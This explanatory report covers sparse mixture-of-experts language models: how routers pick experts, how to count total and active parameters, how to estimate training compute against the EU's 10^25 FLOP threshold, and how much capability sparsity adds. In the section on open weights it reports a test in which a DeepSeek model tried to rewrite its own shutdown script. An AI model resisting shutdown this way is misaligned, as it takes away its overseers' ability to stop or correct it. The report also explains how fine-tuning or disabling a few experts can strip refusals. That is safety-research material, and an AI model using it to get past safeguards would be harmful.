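# Safety and governance of sparse mixture-of-experts models

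## How a mixture-of-experts model works and how common the design is

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that contains many parallel blocks of parameters, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each piece of input. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The best-known examples are large language models, which read and write text in tokens (words or pieces of words). A dense model uses every parameter for every token, while a sparse mixture-of-experts model uses a small subset that varies from token to token.

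Developers choose this design mostly for economic reasons. A model with more parameters can store more and usually performs better, but every parameter used in a calculation adds arithmetic. A sparse model uses only some of its parameters to process each token, so its size is described by two numbers. Total parameters are all those the model stores, and active parameters are those it uses for one token. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, a little under 4% of the total, according to the technical report *Kimi K3* (2026). *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) calls the design the dominant choice for scaling language models.

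### One token, one layer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer carries each token through a stack of layers as a long list of numbers, the hidden state. In Kimi K3 the list has 7,168 entries and the stack has 93 layers, according to the model card from Kimi, the name under which Moonshot publishes. Each layer updates the hidden state twice. First, attention brings in information from the other tokens of the text. Then a feed-forward block works on the token by itself: it multiplies the hidden state by two matrices, lets some of the resulting numbers through and damps others, and multiplies by a third matrix to get back to the original length. With $x$ for the hidden state as it enters the block, the usual version is

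$$E(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and Swish is a smooth function that passes large positive values and squashes strongly negative ones towards zero. The three matrices hold the block's parameters. The layer adds the output of each step to the hidden state and does not overwrite it. Contributions therefore sum, and a researcher can ask what a single block added, or take the block out and see what goes missing.

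A sparse layer leaves attention alone. It replaces the one feed-forward block with $N$ experts, each a feed-forward block with its own matrices, and adds a router, a small trained component that decides which experts run. A token then goes through four steps:

1. The router multiplies $x$ by a matrix $W_r$ with one row per expert, which gives $N$ scores.
2. The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores and ignores the others.
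3. It turns the $k$ surviving scores into gate weights, positive numbers that add up to 1.
4. It runs those $k$ experts and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its gate weight.

In the notation of Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, with the normalisation written out:

$$r(x) = W_r x, \qquad g_i(x) = \frac{e^{r_i(x)}}{\sum_{j\in \text{TopK}(r(x))} e^{r_j(x)}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i\in \text{TopK}(r(x))} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

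In a toy layer with four experts and $k = 2$, suppose the router gives a token scores of 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0. The layer runs only experts 1 and 3, which have the two highest scores. Since $e^{2.0} \approx 7.39$ and $e^{1.0} \approx 2.72$, their gate weights are 7.39/10.11 ≈ 0.73 and 2.72/10.11 ≈ 0.27. If expert 1 outputs (2, 1) and expert 3 outputs (0, −1), the layer's output is 0.73 × (2, 1) + 0.27 × (0, −1) ≈ (1.46, 0.46).

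If further training lowers expert 3's score from 1.0 to 0.4, expert 2, at 0.5, takes its place and enters with a weight of about 0.18. A small change in one score has swapped a whole block of parameters for another. Papers call this a routing shift or routing drift. A dense model has no equivalent, because nothing in it switches on or off in this way.

Each sparse layer has its own router and its own experts. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, one of which is dense. Each of the other 92 selects 16 of its 896 experts per token, so each token uses 1,472 of the model's roughly 82,000 experts. The routers select again for every token, so the model may use a large part of its parameters over a long answer. The "104 billion active" parameters are therefore not a fixed smaller model that someone could extract.

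Real routers sometimes differ from the textbook version. Some compute the gate weights with a function other than the exponential. Lockwood notes in *DeepSeek V4 Pro* that the first three layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the largest model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, use hash routing, in which a fixed rule assigns tokens to experts without learned scores. Anyone trying to infer the model's behaviour from its router therefore has no learned routing to examine in those three layers.

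### Shared experts and balanced loads

Many designs add a shared expert, which runs for every token regardless of the router; the other experts are called routed experts. The shared expert is meant to hold knowledge that all text needs, so that the routed experts need not each learn it again. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model in which each sparse layer has 128 routed experts and one shared expert twice as wide as any of them. Experts of both kinds hold 29.8 billion of the model's 31.7 billion parameters, or 94%. The remaining parts, including attention, run for every token, as the shared expert does. This limits any plan to make a model safe by deleting routed experts, because the deletion cannot remove what the always-active parts have learned.

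Routers also tend to overuse some experts. An expert that gets a few more tokens early on learns faster, earns higher scores, and so gets still more tokens, while others stay nearly untrained. Uneven use also slows the hardware, because operators spread the experts over many chips and the other chips must wait for the one with the most popular expert. Developers therefore try to make the router spread tokens evenly. The older method adds a penalty for uneven use, called an auxiliary loss, to the training objective. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, instead relies mainly on adjusting how easily each expert gets picked. For Kimi K3, Kimi (2026) describes "Quantile Balancing", which sets the allocation directly from the distribution of router scores.

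Because of load balancing, training is unlikely to produce a cleanly separated "bioweapons expert" on its own. An expert that handled only a rare and dangerous subject would be idle most of the time, and load balancing works against such idleness. This is an inference from the mechanism, not a measured result.

### A few large experts or many small ones

Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released in December 2023, has eight experts per layer and routes each token to two of them. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) reports that Mixtral has 47 billion total parameters, about 13 billion of them active. Several of the safety experiments below use Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 2026 model from Alibaba with 35 billion total parameters and 3 billion active, as its name indicates. Each layer has one shared expert and 256 routed experts, eight of which are used for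 each token. A token therefore passes through about 3% of the routed experts in a layer, compared with a quarter in Mixtral.

The number of possible combinations differs far more. There are 28 ways to choose two experts out of eight, and about 410 trillion ways to choose eight out of 256. A developer can move from the first style to the second by dividing the experts into smaller ones, without raising the number of active expert parameters. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Image Generators with Better Representations* (2026) does this in steps for image models, going from eight experts with one chosen to 64 with eight chosen, and then to seven chosen plus one shared, while keeping the experts' active parameters equal to those of one dense block. Only the router grows, because it needs a row of weights for each expert. In the paper's small models, it adds as much as 43% to the active parameters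 at 1,024 experts, and in a larger text-to-image model it adds under 2% at up to 512.

The two styles differ in ways that matter for safety research. Removing one of Mixtral's experts takes out an eighth of a layer's expert capacity, which would probably cause general damage. When a layer has 256 experts, removing one takes out very little, so any effect on refusals is easier to attribute to that expert. But there are far more candidates to search, and a function may be spread across dozens of them. Results from Mixtral may not carry over to a Qwen or DeepSeek model. A section below covers what the experts specialise in.

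Shazeer and colleagues introduced the sparsely gated layer for language models in 2017. Fedus and colleagues simplified it in the Switch Transformer, published in 2022, by sending each token to a single expert. Mixtral then brought the design to many people who download models. The number of experts has grown since. *Tying the Loop* (2026) lists 128 for Qwen3, 256 for DeepSeek-V3 and 384 for Kimi K2, and Kimi K3 has 896. Total parameter counts have also risen. DeepSeek-V3 had 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active. Seven months later, *Kimi K2* (2025) reported 1 trillion parameters, about 50% more, but only 32 billion active.

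Sparsity does not reduce the memory a model needs. *Tying the Loop* points out that all the experts have to stay in memory because the router may select any of them for the next token. Kimi recommends running K3 on 64 or more accelerators. Total size therefore limits who can run or retrain a model, which for the largest models is a modest practical barrier to misuse.

### Refusals, fine-tuning and open weights

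Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus (15.5 trillion tokens for Kimi K2) and picks up whatever the corpus contains, including material on pathogens and malware. A later stage, which the model card from DeepSeek (2026) calls optimisation training, uses question-and-answer pairs that people or programs construct. This stage includes refusal training, in which developers pair harmful requests with answers that decline, or let the model write several answers and reward those that decline, until refusing becomes the likely response. Refusal training has no step that deletes what the model learned in pre-training, and Jin and colleagues argue that it leaves hazardous knowledge unchanged and gives only shallow protection. Developers can also intervene earlier by changing the training data. Stan (2026) reports in *Alibaba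 launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that for Qwen4-Max, its flagship of November 2026, Alibaba both removed training data aimed at boosting cyberattack skills and added safety training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A hospital might use it to teach a model the style of its clinical notes. It uses the same algorithm as the original training, which compares the model's prediction with the example and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Some people update every parameter, while others update only a small set of added ones, which takes far fewer computing resources. In a sparse model, each token in the example directly updates only the experts that the router picked for it, and it can also update the router. Since refusals also come from training, more training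 can erode them. This is called harmful fine-tuning, whether or not anyone intends it. Removed knowledge can return in a similar way. Jin and colleagues cite 2024 work by Doshi and Stickland in which ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated data restored knowledge that earlier methods had suppressed.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and change. Alibaba published Qwen4-35B-A3B, a successor to the Qwen3.5 model above, under the Apache 2.0 licence. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) notes that users may modify it, use it commercially and run it with tools for local machines. An open-weight release provides less than an open-source one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that shipped the recipe for its training data, so outsiders usually cannot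 check what a model learned from. A downloaded model also comes without the filters that a company runs around its own service.

In a test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 accounts for this difference by requiring separate approvals for hosting a model and for releasing its weights, which the developer cannot recall afterwards. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) adds that candidates for open release must be tested without service-level safeguards.

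### Who uses the design in late 2026

The sparse design is close to standard among large open-weight models. Mistral's Large 4, described by Franzen (2026) in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’*, follows Large 3, a sparse model with 675 billion parameters. South Korea's state-backed effort to build national models produced A.X K2. Its developers raised the number of routed experts from 192 in the previous version to 256 while keeping 33 billion parameters active, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). In the United States, the start-up Arcee AI began the year with Trinity Large, which has 400 billion total parameters and 13 billion active, according to Raschka (2026) in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*. The table gives developers' figures for five current models, taken from press reports in two cases.

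| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | *Kimi K3* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | DeepSeek |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 4.9% | Franzen |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% | *A.X K2 Technical Report* |
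| Qwen4-35B-A3B | Alibaba | 35 billion | about 3 billion | about 9% | TechNode |

Moonshot has since released the weights of a successor, K3.1 Pro, which Kimi places in the "3T-class". Huxiu's *8万亿，梁文锋也开始卷“超大”* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press, relays reports that DeepSeek plans an 8-trillion-parameter model and that ByteDance is pre-training one that may reach 10 trillion.

Closed models are harder to classify because companies differ in how much they disclose. Alibaba has not released the weights of Qwen4-Max but says it is a mixture of experts with 2.4 trillion parameters; Radar Digital's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026) gives 71 billion active. Google described its Gemini 2.5 models as sparse mixtures of experts in their 2025 technical report but did not give their size. Anthropic does not publish parameter counts. Huxiu, citing the Financial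 Times, repeats an industry estimate of about 8 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Mythos 5, but a third-hand estimate should carry little weight in any formal judgement.

Outsiders do not know the architecture of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the two closed models that the Kimi K3 report ranks above its own. Both may well be sparse, since Anthropic and OpenAI have the same economic reasons to use the design as other developers, but neither company has said so. On the capability index that Mozilla cites for 1 September 2026, the top four models were all closed and the next four were all open. Research on experts and routers can be applied with confidence only to the second group.

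A regulator with a copy of Qwen4-35B-A3B, or a firm that wants to build on it, would face several questions. Does a legal threshold count all 35 billion parameters or only the 3 billion active ones, and how much compute was used to train the model? Is it about as capable as a dense model with 3 billion parameters, 35 billion, or some number in between? How many experts do its refusals depend on? If only a handful, anyone who finds those experts can switch them off. Would a customer's harmless fine-tuning change the routing and remove the refusals? Could Alibaba have concentrated hazardous knowledge in a few experts and deleted them before release, and would the deletion have survived the first round of retraining? When a hosting company offers what it calls the same model, but with compressed parameters or some experts missing, which earlier test results still hold?

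## Counting a sparse model's parameters and training compute

Checking a sparse model against a legal or technical limit requires its total parameter count, its active parameter count and its training compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The two parameter counts can differ by a factor of thirty, and a reviewer who estimates compute from the wrong one will be off by the same factor.

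### Total and active parameters

For an open-weight model, a reviewer can calculate the total parameter count from the weight files, which list the shape of every matrix, by multiplying each matrix's rows by its columns and adding up the results. File size is a poor substitute for this count because developers store parameters at different precisions. For example, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes routed experts in a four-bit format, which takes half a byte per parameter, compared with two bytes for a 16-bit format.

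The active count is the total minus the experts that sit idle for a given token. If each of $L$ sparse layers has $E$ routed experts of $p$ parameters and runs $k$ of them, then

$$N_{\text{active}} = N_{\text{total}} - L\,(E-k)\,p$$

The active parameter count includes shared experts, attention and the routers. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate it by hand. One of its small models has 244.4 million total parameters and eight layers of 64 experts, four of which run per token. Each expert works out to 338,688 parameters, or three 336-by-336 matrices. The 60 idle experts in each of the eight layers add up to 162.6 million parameters. Subtracting these from the total leaves 81.8 million active parameters, which matches the paper's figure.

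Published active counts follow different conventions, which usually differ in how they treat the embeddings, the two large tables that turn tokens into hidden states at the start and hidden states into token scores at the end. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) excludes both tables when it gives Nemotron 3 Nano 3.2 billion active parameters out of 31.6 billion. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the first open-weight model from the company Reflection, includes only the output table. Beam's convention is the right one for counting compute, because the model multiplies by the whole output table but only looks up a row in the input table. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, each table holds 0.41 billion parameters. That is about a seventh of the count for a model with 3 billion active parameters, but only about 1% for one with 40 billion.

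Occasionally a model has more than one active parameter count. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists "8B/16B". A reviewer would have to find out how many tokens the model was trained on at each count before estimating its training compute.

### Where 6ND comes from

Nearly all the arithmetic in a transformer is matrix multiplication. A matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns has $mn$ parameters, and it multiplies one vector $x$ for each token that passes through it.

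1. In the forward pass the model computes $y = Wx$. Each parameter multiplies one entry of $x$, and the chip adds the product to a running sum. That makes $2mn$ operations.
2. In the backward pass the training algorithm starts from $\delta$, which expresses how the error changes with $y$. It computes $W^{\top}\delta$ to pass the error down to the layer below, for another $2mn$.
3. It also computes $\delta x^{\top}$, which gives the direction in which to change each parameter, and adds this to the same quantity for the other tokens in the batch. That is a further $2mn$.

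Each parameter therefore costs two operations forward and four backward for every token. With $N$ parameters at work and $D$ training tokens,

$$C \approx 6ND$$

An expert that the router did not pick receives no $x$ and no $\delta$, so none of the three steps requires computation in that expert for that token. $N$ must therefore be the active parameter count. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* trains a family of models with 81.8 million active parameters and total parameter counts from 81.8 million to 764.6 million, each on 1.6 billion tokens. The formula gives the same training compute for each model, about 7.9 × 10^17 FLOP.

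The optimiser, the part of the training program that changes the parameters, has to process all of them, idle or not. This adds little to training time because it happens only once per batch, and a batch holds tens of millions of tokens. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) report in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that the optimiser took 0.29 seconds of a 19.9-second training step for their own model.

A more serious omission is the operations attention uses to multiply tokens' vectors with one another, which increase with the length of the text. Zhao and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token for texts of 4,096 tokens. The short formula gives 222 billion (six times 37 billion active parameters), which is 11% too low. Training on much longer texts can widen the gap.

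### Worked counts

DeepSeek-V3, with its 37 billion active parameters, went through 14.8 trillion tokens of pre-training, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Hence

$$C \approx 6 \times (37\times10^{9}) \times (14.8\times10^{12}) \approx 3.3\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Using the total of 671 billion parameters instead gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, eighteen times as much. The two results fall on opposite sides of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities.

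The training compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, comes to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, based on the 33 trillion training tokens that *DeepSeek-V4* reports. The table also includes three other 2026 models: Beam, Trinity Large, and the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) gives all three inputs for Trinity Large.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Pre-training tokens | 6ND, active (correct) | 6ND, total (wrong) |
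|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| Beam | 501.3 billion | 23.4 billion | 23.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^25 |

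All five models are below 10^25 on the correct count, but the wrong count puts them above it. V4-Pro is only 3% below, a gap that another trillion tokens of training would close, as would an attention correction a third the size of DeepSeek-V3's. V4-Pro is therefore best listed as "about 10^25", without saying which side it is on.

### Checking against the hardware

The other way to estimate compute starts from the chips:

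$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical peak that the training run achieves. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Zhao and colleagues report a utilisation of 38.94%, at 385 trillion operations per second, which implies a peak of 989 trillion. The product is

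$$(2.664\times10^{6}) \times 3{,}600 \times (989\times10^{12}) \times 0.3894 \approx 3.7\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is 12% above the 6ND figure and agrees almost exactly with 250 billion operations per token times 14.8 trillion tokens. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because engineers normally calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations per token, so the hardware-based count already includes the architecture-based one. The comparison does test the number of tokens. The cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, and 2.664 million chip-hours on 2,048 chips is 54 days, which gives 14.8 trillion.

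Even at 100% utilisation, the chips could have performed only 9.5 × 10^24 operations at their 16-bit peak. The estimate based on total parameters, 6.0 × 10^25, is more than six times that, which rules it out regardless of the model's architecture.

Two mistakes are easy to make in the hardware estimate. The first is to pair a utilisation figure with the wrong peak speed. DeepSeek trained V3 largely in an eight-bit format, for which such chips are about twice as fast, but Zhao and colleagues measured its utilisation of 38.94% against the 16-bit peak. Using that figure with the eight-bit peak would double the estimate. The second is to borrow a utilisation figure from a dense model. Routing tokens between chips takes time, and in the small models of *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) mean utilisation fell from 35.7% with one expert to 22.0% with 32. The evidence for large models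 is mixed. *Dion3* (2026) takes 40% as typical of big sparse models on H100 chips, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% in steady running and 18% averaged over the run. A reviewer who has only chip-hours should use a range, perhaps 20% to 40%, throughout the calculation.

Developers often publish the inputs for only one method of estimating training compute. A table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists training tokens but no chip-hours for the sparse models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. For OpenAI's gpt-oss, it lists 2.1 million H100 hours but no token count. At 20% to 40% utilisation, those hours come to between 1.5 and 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, an estimate that can't be checked from the table.

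### What the official guidance counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement of the AI Act on the interpretation they set out. Their annex offers the short formula 6PD, where P is the total number of parameters, only for some dense language models. For other models, the general rule is to multiply the number of passes by the number of operations in a full pass. For a sparse model, the result depends on active parameters, since idle experts perform no operations. The annex does not spell this out, and a hurried reader could easily apply 6PD to a sparse model using its total parameters.

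Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, are explicit: for a mixture of experts, count only the active parameters. They do leave a trap in their own annex, in a formula for training with some parameters frozen:

$$(2 \times \text{active} + 4 \times \text{total}) \times D$$

There, "active" means parameters that training is allowed to change. The formula makes sense with that meaning, because a frozen parameter skips step 3 above and takes four operations instead of six. But using the sparse-model meaning of "active" in the formula gives a training compute of 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, about twelve times too much.

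The European Commission lets providers use either method, provided that they document their assumptions and that, in their best judgement, the estimate is within 30% of the reported figure. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. A typical disagreement can therefore exceed the permitted error. Because the margin is a share of the reported figure, the error is 40% if a provider reports the lower estimate and the higher one is true, and 29% if the reverse happens. Erben and colleagues propose reporting both estimates and using their geometric mean, which in the typical case is within 20% of either. (The study's annex uses the harmonic mean instead, which changes the result by less than 2%.) For DeepSeek-V3, the geometric mean is 3.5 × 10^24.

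A larger disagreement is over which compute to count. Applying 6ND to pre-training tokens leaves out all later compute. The Commission wants providers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, even samples the developer discards. Erben and colleagues would leave out reusable synthetic data and would not require detailed tracking of items that together make up less than 20% of the total. Both exclude failed experiments.

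Beam shows how much this can matter. Reflection ran reinforcement learning on 10,500 GB300 chips for four weeks. In this stage, the model produces attempts at tasks and training rewards the good ones. Erben and colleagues count such loops, and the Commission's general rule seems to cover them too. At the peak speed Reflection uses for its utilisation figures, 2,250 trillion operations per second per chip, the chips could have performed 5.7 × 10^25 operations. If they all ran throughout at only 12% utilisation, reinforcement learning took twice the compute of pre-training and Beam's total is above 10^25. But generating text usually keeps chips far less busy than pre-training does, and an estimate based on the number of attempts is much lower. Reflection reports over 100 million attempts. If each averaged 50,000 tokens, with two operations per active parameter to generate a token and six to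 train on it, reinforcement learning took about 9 × 10^23 operations, or 28% of pre-training compute. We would need Reflection's own token counts to tell which estimate is closer.

### Models assembled from trained models

A developer can build a sparse model from several finished dense models by installing their feed-forward blocks as the experts of a new model, adding routers, and training the result briefly so that the parts work together. Applying 6ND to that last stage alone counts only a small fraction of the compute used to produce the weights.

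Erben and colleagues consider a developer who combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture of experts. They suggest counting only the compute of the largest constituent, which gives 10^25 FLOP. They argue that the combined model mostly draws on abilities its parts already had, much as an ensemble does when it passes each question to the most suitable of several separate models. They concede that the rule would let a developer hide compute by surrounding one large model with many slightly smaller ones, and say regulators may have to change it if that happens.

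Under paragraph 121 of the European Commission's guidelines, however, a developer who combines weights or builds on existing ones should include the compute used to train those weights in the cumulative figure. The same ten models then total 10^26 FLOP.

Joint training adds to the total compute under either reading. Suppose each constituent is a dense model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 24 trillion tokens, which takes about 10^25 FLOP. If two experts run per token, the assembled model has at most 140 billion active parameters, and training it on another trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

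| Method | Ten models at 10^25 FLOP each, plus joint training |
|---|---|
| 6ND on the joint training alone | 0.08 × 10^25 |
| Largest constituent (the study's suggestion) | 1.08 × 10^25 |
| All constituents (paragraph 121) | 10.08 × 10^25 |

The paragraph 121 figure is the one to use for an EU assessment, since the study does not represent the Commission's position. It is also the sounder default, because the largest-constituent rule assumes that assembly adds little new capability, and the study supports this assumption with an analogy rather than a measurement.

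If the ten models share an ancestor, adding their totals counts the ancestor's compute ten times. For model merging, where developers average the weights of several models into one, Erben and colleagues count the shared base once and add the compute used to train each model further. If specialising each of ten models took 10^24 FLOP, and training their common base took 9 × 10^24, the total would be 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Paragraph 121 does not address shared bases, but counting the same operations twice would be hard to justify under any reading.

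When a new model is instead distilled from existing ones, learning from their outputs without taking over any of their weights, the Commission excludes the compute that trained those teachers. The ten models could therefore transfer much of their knowledge without their own training compute counting toward the new model's total. Developers already use a related method. DeepSeek, for example, trained a separate specialist model for each domain, such as mathematics or coding, and distilled them into the final V4 models. The exclusion could matter for V4-Pro, whose pre-training compute alone is 3% below the threshold.

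In the most common case, which is simpler, developers start from a single existing model. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker et al., 2026) describes a model for legal and tax work built by further training Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a sparse model with 17 billion active parameters. The developers had at most 368 B200 chips, and the final run took three weeks. Assuming the same peak speed as for Beam and 20% to 40% utilisation, that run used at most 3 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP. If Alibaba trained the original model on 36 trillion tokens, as it did the earlier Qwen3, the inherited compute is 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, six to twelve times as much. A reviewer who looked only at Thomson's own training run would miss most of the compute behind the model.

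## How much capability sparsity adds for the same training compute

All five models counted above fall below 10^25 FLOP because idle experts do no arithmetic. A compute threshold is a stand-in for capability, so this outcome is fair only if sparse models get about as much capability from each operation as dense ones do. Sparse models get more, and in measured results a dense model needs roughly two to seven times the training compute to match one. The multiple depends mostly on how few of its experts the sparse model uses, and extrapolations to the largest training runs give higher figures.

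### What a scaling law predicts

Developers track pre-training by the loss. For each token of a text, they take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, and average over the text. Lower is better. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts the loss from the model's size and its data. For dense models the usual form is

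$$L(N,D)=\frac{a}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{b}{D^{\beta}}+e$$

where the first term shrinks as parameters $N$ are added, the second shrinks as training tokens $D$ are added, and $e$ is the part of the text that no model could predict. With compute fixed at 6ND, a larger model means fewer tokens, so each budget has a best split between the two. Along those best splits the loss falls roughly as a small power of compute. If the power is 0.05, about what early studies of dense models found, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 11%. Conversely, a loss that is 1% lower is worth about 22% more compute, which is why small gaps in loss matter so much below.

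### Adding experts at fixed compute

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, extended the formula to sparse models by adding two terms. With $\rho$ for the share of experts that run, the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{sparse}}=L(N,D)+c\,\rho^{-\lambda}+d\,\rho^{-\delta}N^{-\gamma}$$

Here $L(N,D)$ has the same form as for dense models, $N$ is the total parameter count, and $\rho$ approximates the active share of the parameters. The last term lets the effect of sparsity vary with model size. As sparsity rose in their experiments, loss at a fixed training compute fell steadily, and the best model for each compute budget had more total parameters but fewer active ones. With fewer active parameters, each token takes less compute, so the same budget covers more tokens, while the extra experts add room to store what the model learns.

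In practice, however, memory limits the total parameter count. Under a fixed limit, more sparsity only reduces the number of active parameters, and below a certain model size, the loss falls and then rises as sparsity increases. The best sparsity increases with the limit and decreases with the compute budget.

*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026), a study from Amazon, fitted a law to larger models, with up to 2.7 billion active and 79 billion total parameters. It again found no best sparsity when it counted only FLOP. The sparsest design it considered, with 98.5% of its parameters idle, always did best. An optimum appeared only when the study counted chip time. In five days on four servers of B200 chips, designs with more than 96% of their parameters idle ran too inefficiently to finish the planned number of operations, and a less sparse design reached a loss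 0.031 lower than the sparsest one.

The four largest models in the first section's table leave 95% to 97% of their parameters idle, so they are near that limit, although the limit would differ on another cluster. A developer who pays for chip time therefore has a reason to stop adding experts, but one who wants to stay under a legal FLOP threshold still has a reason to add more.

### The gain as a multiple of compute

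For a threshold, the useful number is the compute-saving factor

$$g=\frac{C_{\text{dense}}}{C_{\text{sparse}}}\quad\text{at equal loss}$$

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, call it "efficiency leverage". They belong to the Ling team at the Chinese company Ant Group and trained over 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters, choosing the learning rate and batch size to suit each compute budget. In the main experiment they held the compute per token constant and enlarged the pool of experts from 2 to 256. At every budget from 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, the sparsest model had the lowest loss. Their fitted formula is

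$$g=\hat{A}^{\,1.23-0.0761\log_{10}C-0.117\log_2 G+0.0167(\log_2 G)^2},\qquad \hat{A}\approx A+0.0163$$

$A$ is the fraction of experts that run, including shared ones. $G$ is twice the length of the hidden state divided by the inner width of one expert, so a high $G$ means many small experts. For $A$ = 3.1%, $G$ = 12 and $C$ = 10^22, the exponent is −0.649 and $g$ is 0.0473^−0.649, or about 7.2. With these logarithm bases, the formula reproduces the paper's figure of over 7. The table applies the formula to three designs.

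| Share of experts active | Expert size | g at 3 × 10^20 FLOP | g at 10^22 FLOP | g at 10^25 FLOP (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | large (G = 2) | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 7.8% | large (G = 2) | 2.8 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| 3.1% | small (G = 12) | 5.1 | 7.2 | 14 |

Tian and colleagues then tested the prediction with one pair of larger models. The sparse model had 17.5 billion total parameters and 0.855 billion active ones, and the dense model had 6.1 billion. Both trained on the same trillion tokens, so the dense model took 7.1 times the compute. Their final losses were within 0.01 of each other, and the sparse model averaged 45.5 across the benchmarks, compared with 44.0 for the dense model. According to the paper's formulas, both trained on three to four times the ideal number of tokens, so the comparison did not favour either much.

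Results from two other laboratories can be used to check the Ling formula. The *Kimi K2* report has no dense baseline, but it compares sparse models with one another. To reach a loss of 1.5, a model using one in 48 experts needed 1.69 times less compute than one using one in 8, 1.39 times less than one using one in 16, and 1.15 times less than one using one in 32. Each doubling of the ratio of total to active experts reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2. The Ling formula predicts that going from one in 8 to one in 48 reduces compute by a factor of 1.7 to 2.2, depending on the compute budget and the size of the experts, so the Kimi K2 result is at the low end.

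*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) compares a sparse model with 26.7 billion total parameters to a dense baseline. Both models use 3.8 billion parameters per token and were trained on 262 billion tokens, or about 6 × 10^21 FLOP each. The validation loss was 1.768 for the dense model and 1.634 for the sparse one. Converting that gap into compute requires assuming an exponent. An exponent of 0.05 gives a $g$ of about 4.8, and exponents from 0.04 to 0.06 give roughly 4 to 7.

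If sparsity reduces the training compute needed for a given capability by a factor of $g$, a sparse model trained with 10^25/$g$ FLOP matches a dense model trained with 10^25 FLOP. That is 5 × 10^24 FLOP for $g$ = 2 and 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP for $g$ = 7. Of the five models counted in the previous section, only DeepSeek-V4-Pro would match a dense model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP if $g$ = 2. All except Trinity Large would if $g$ = 7.

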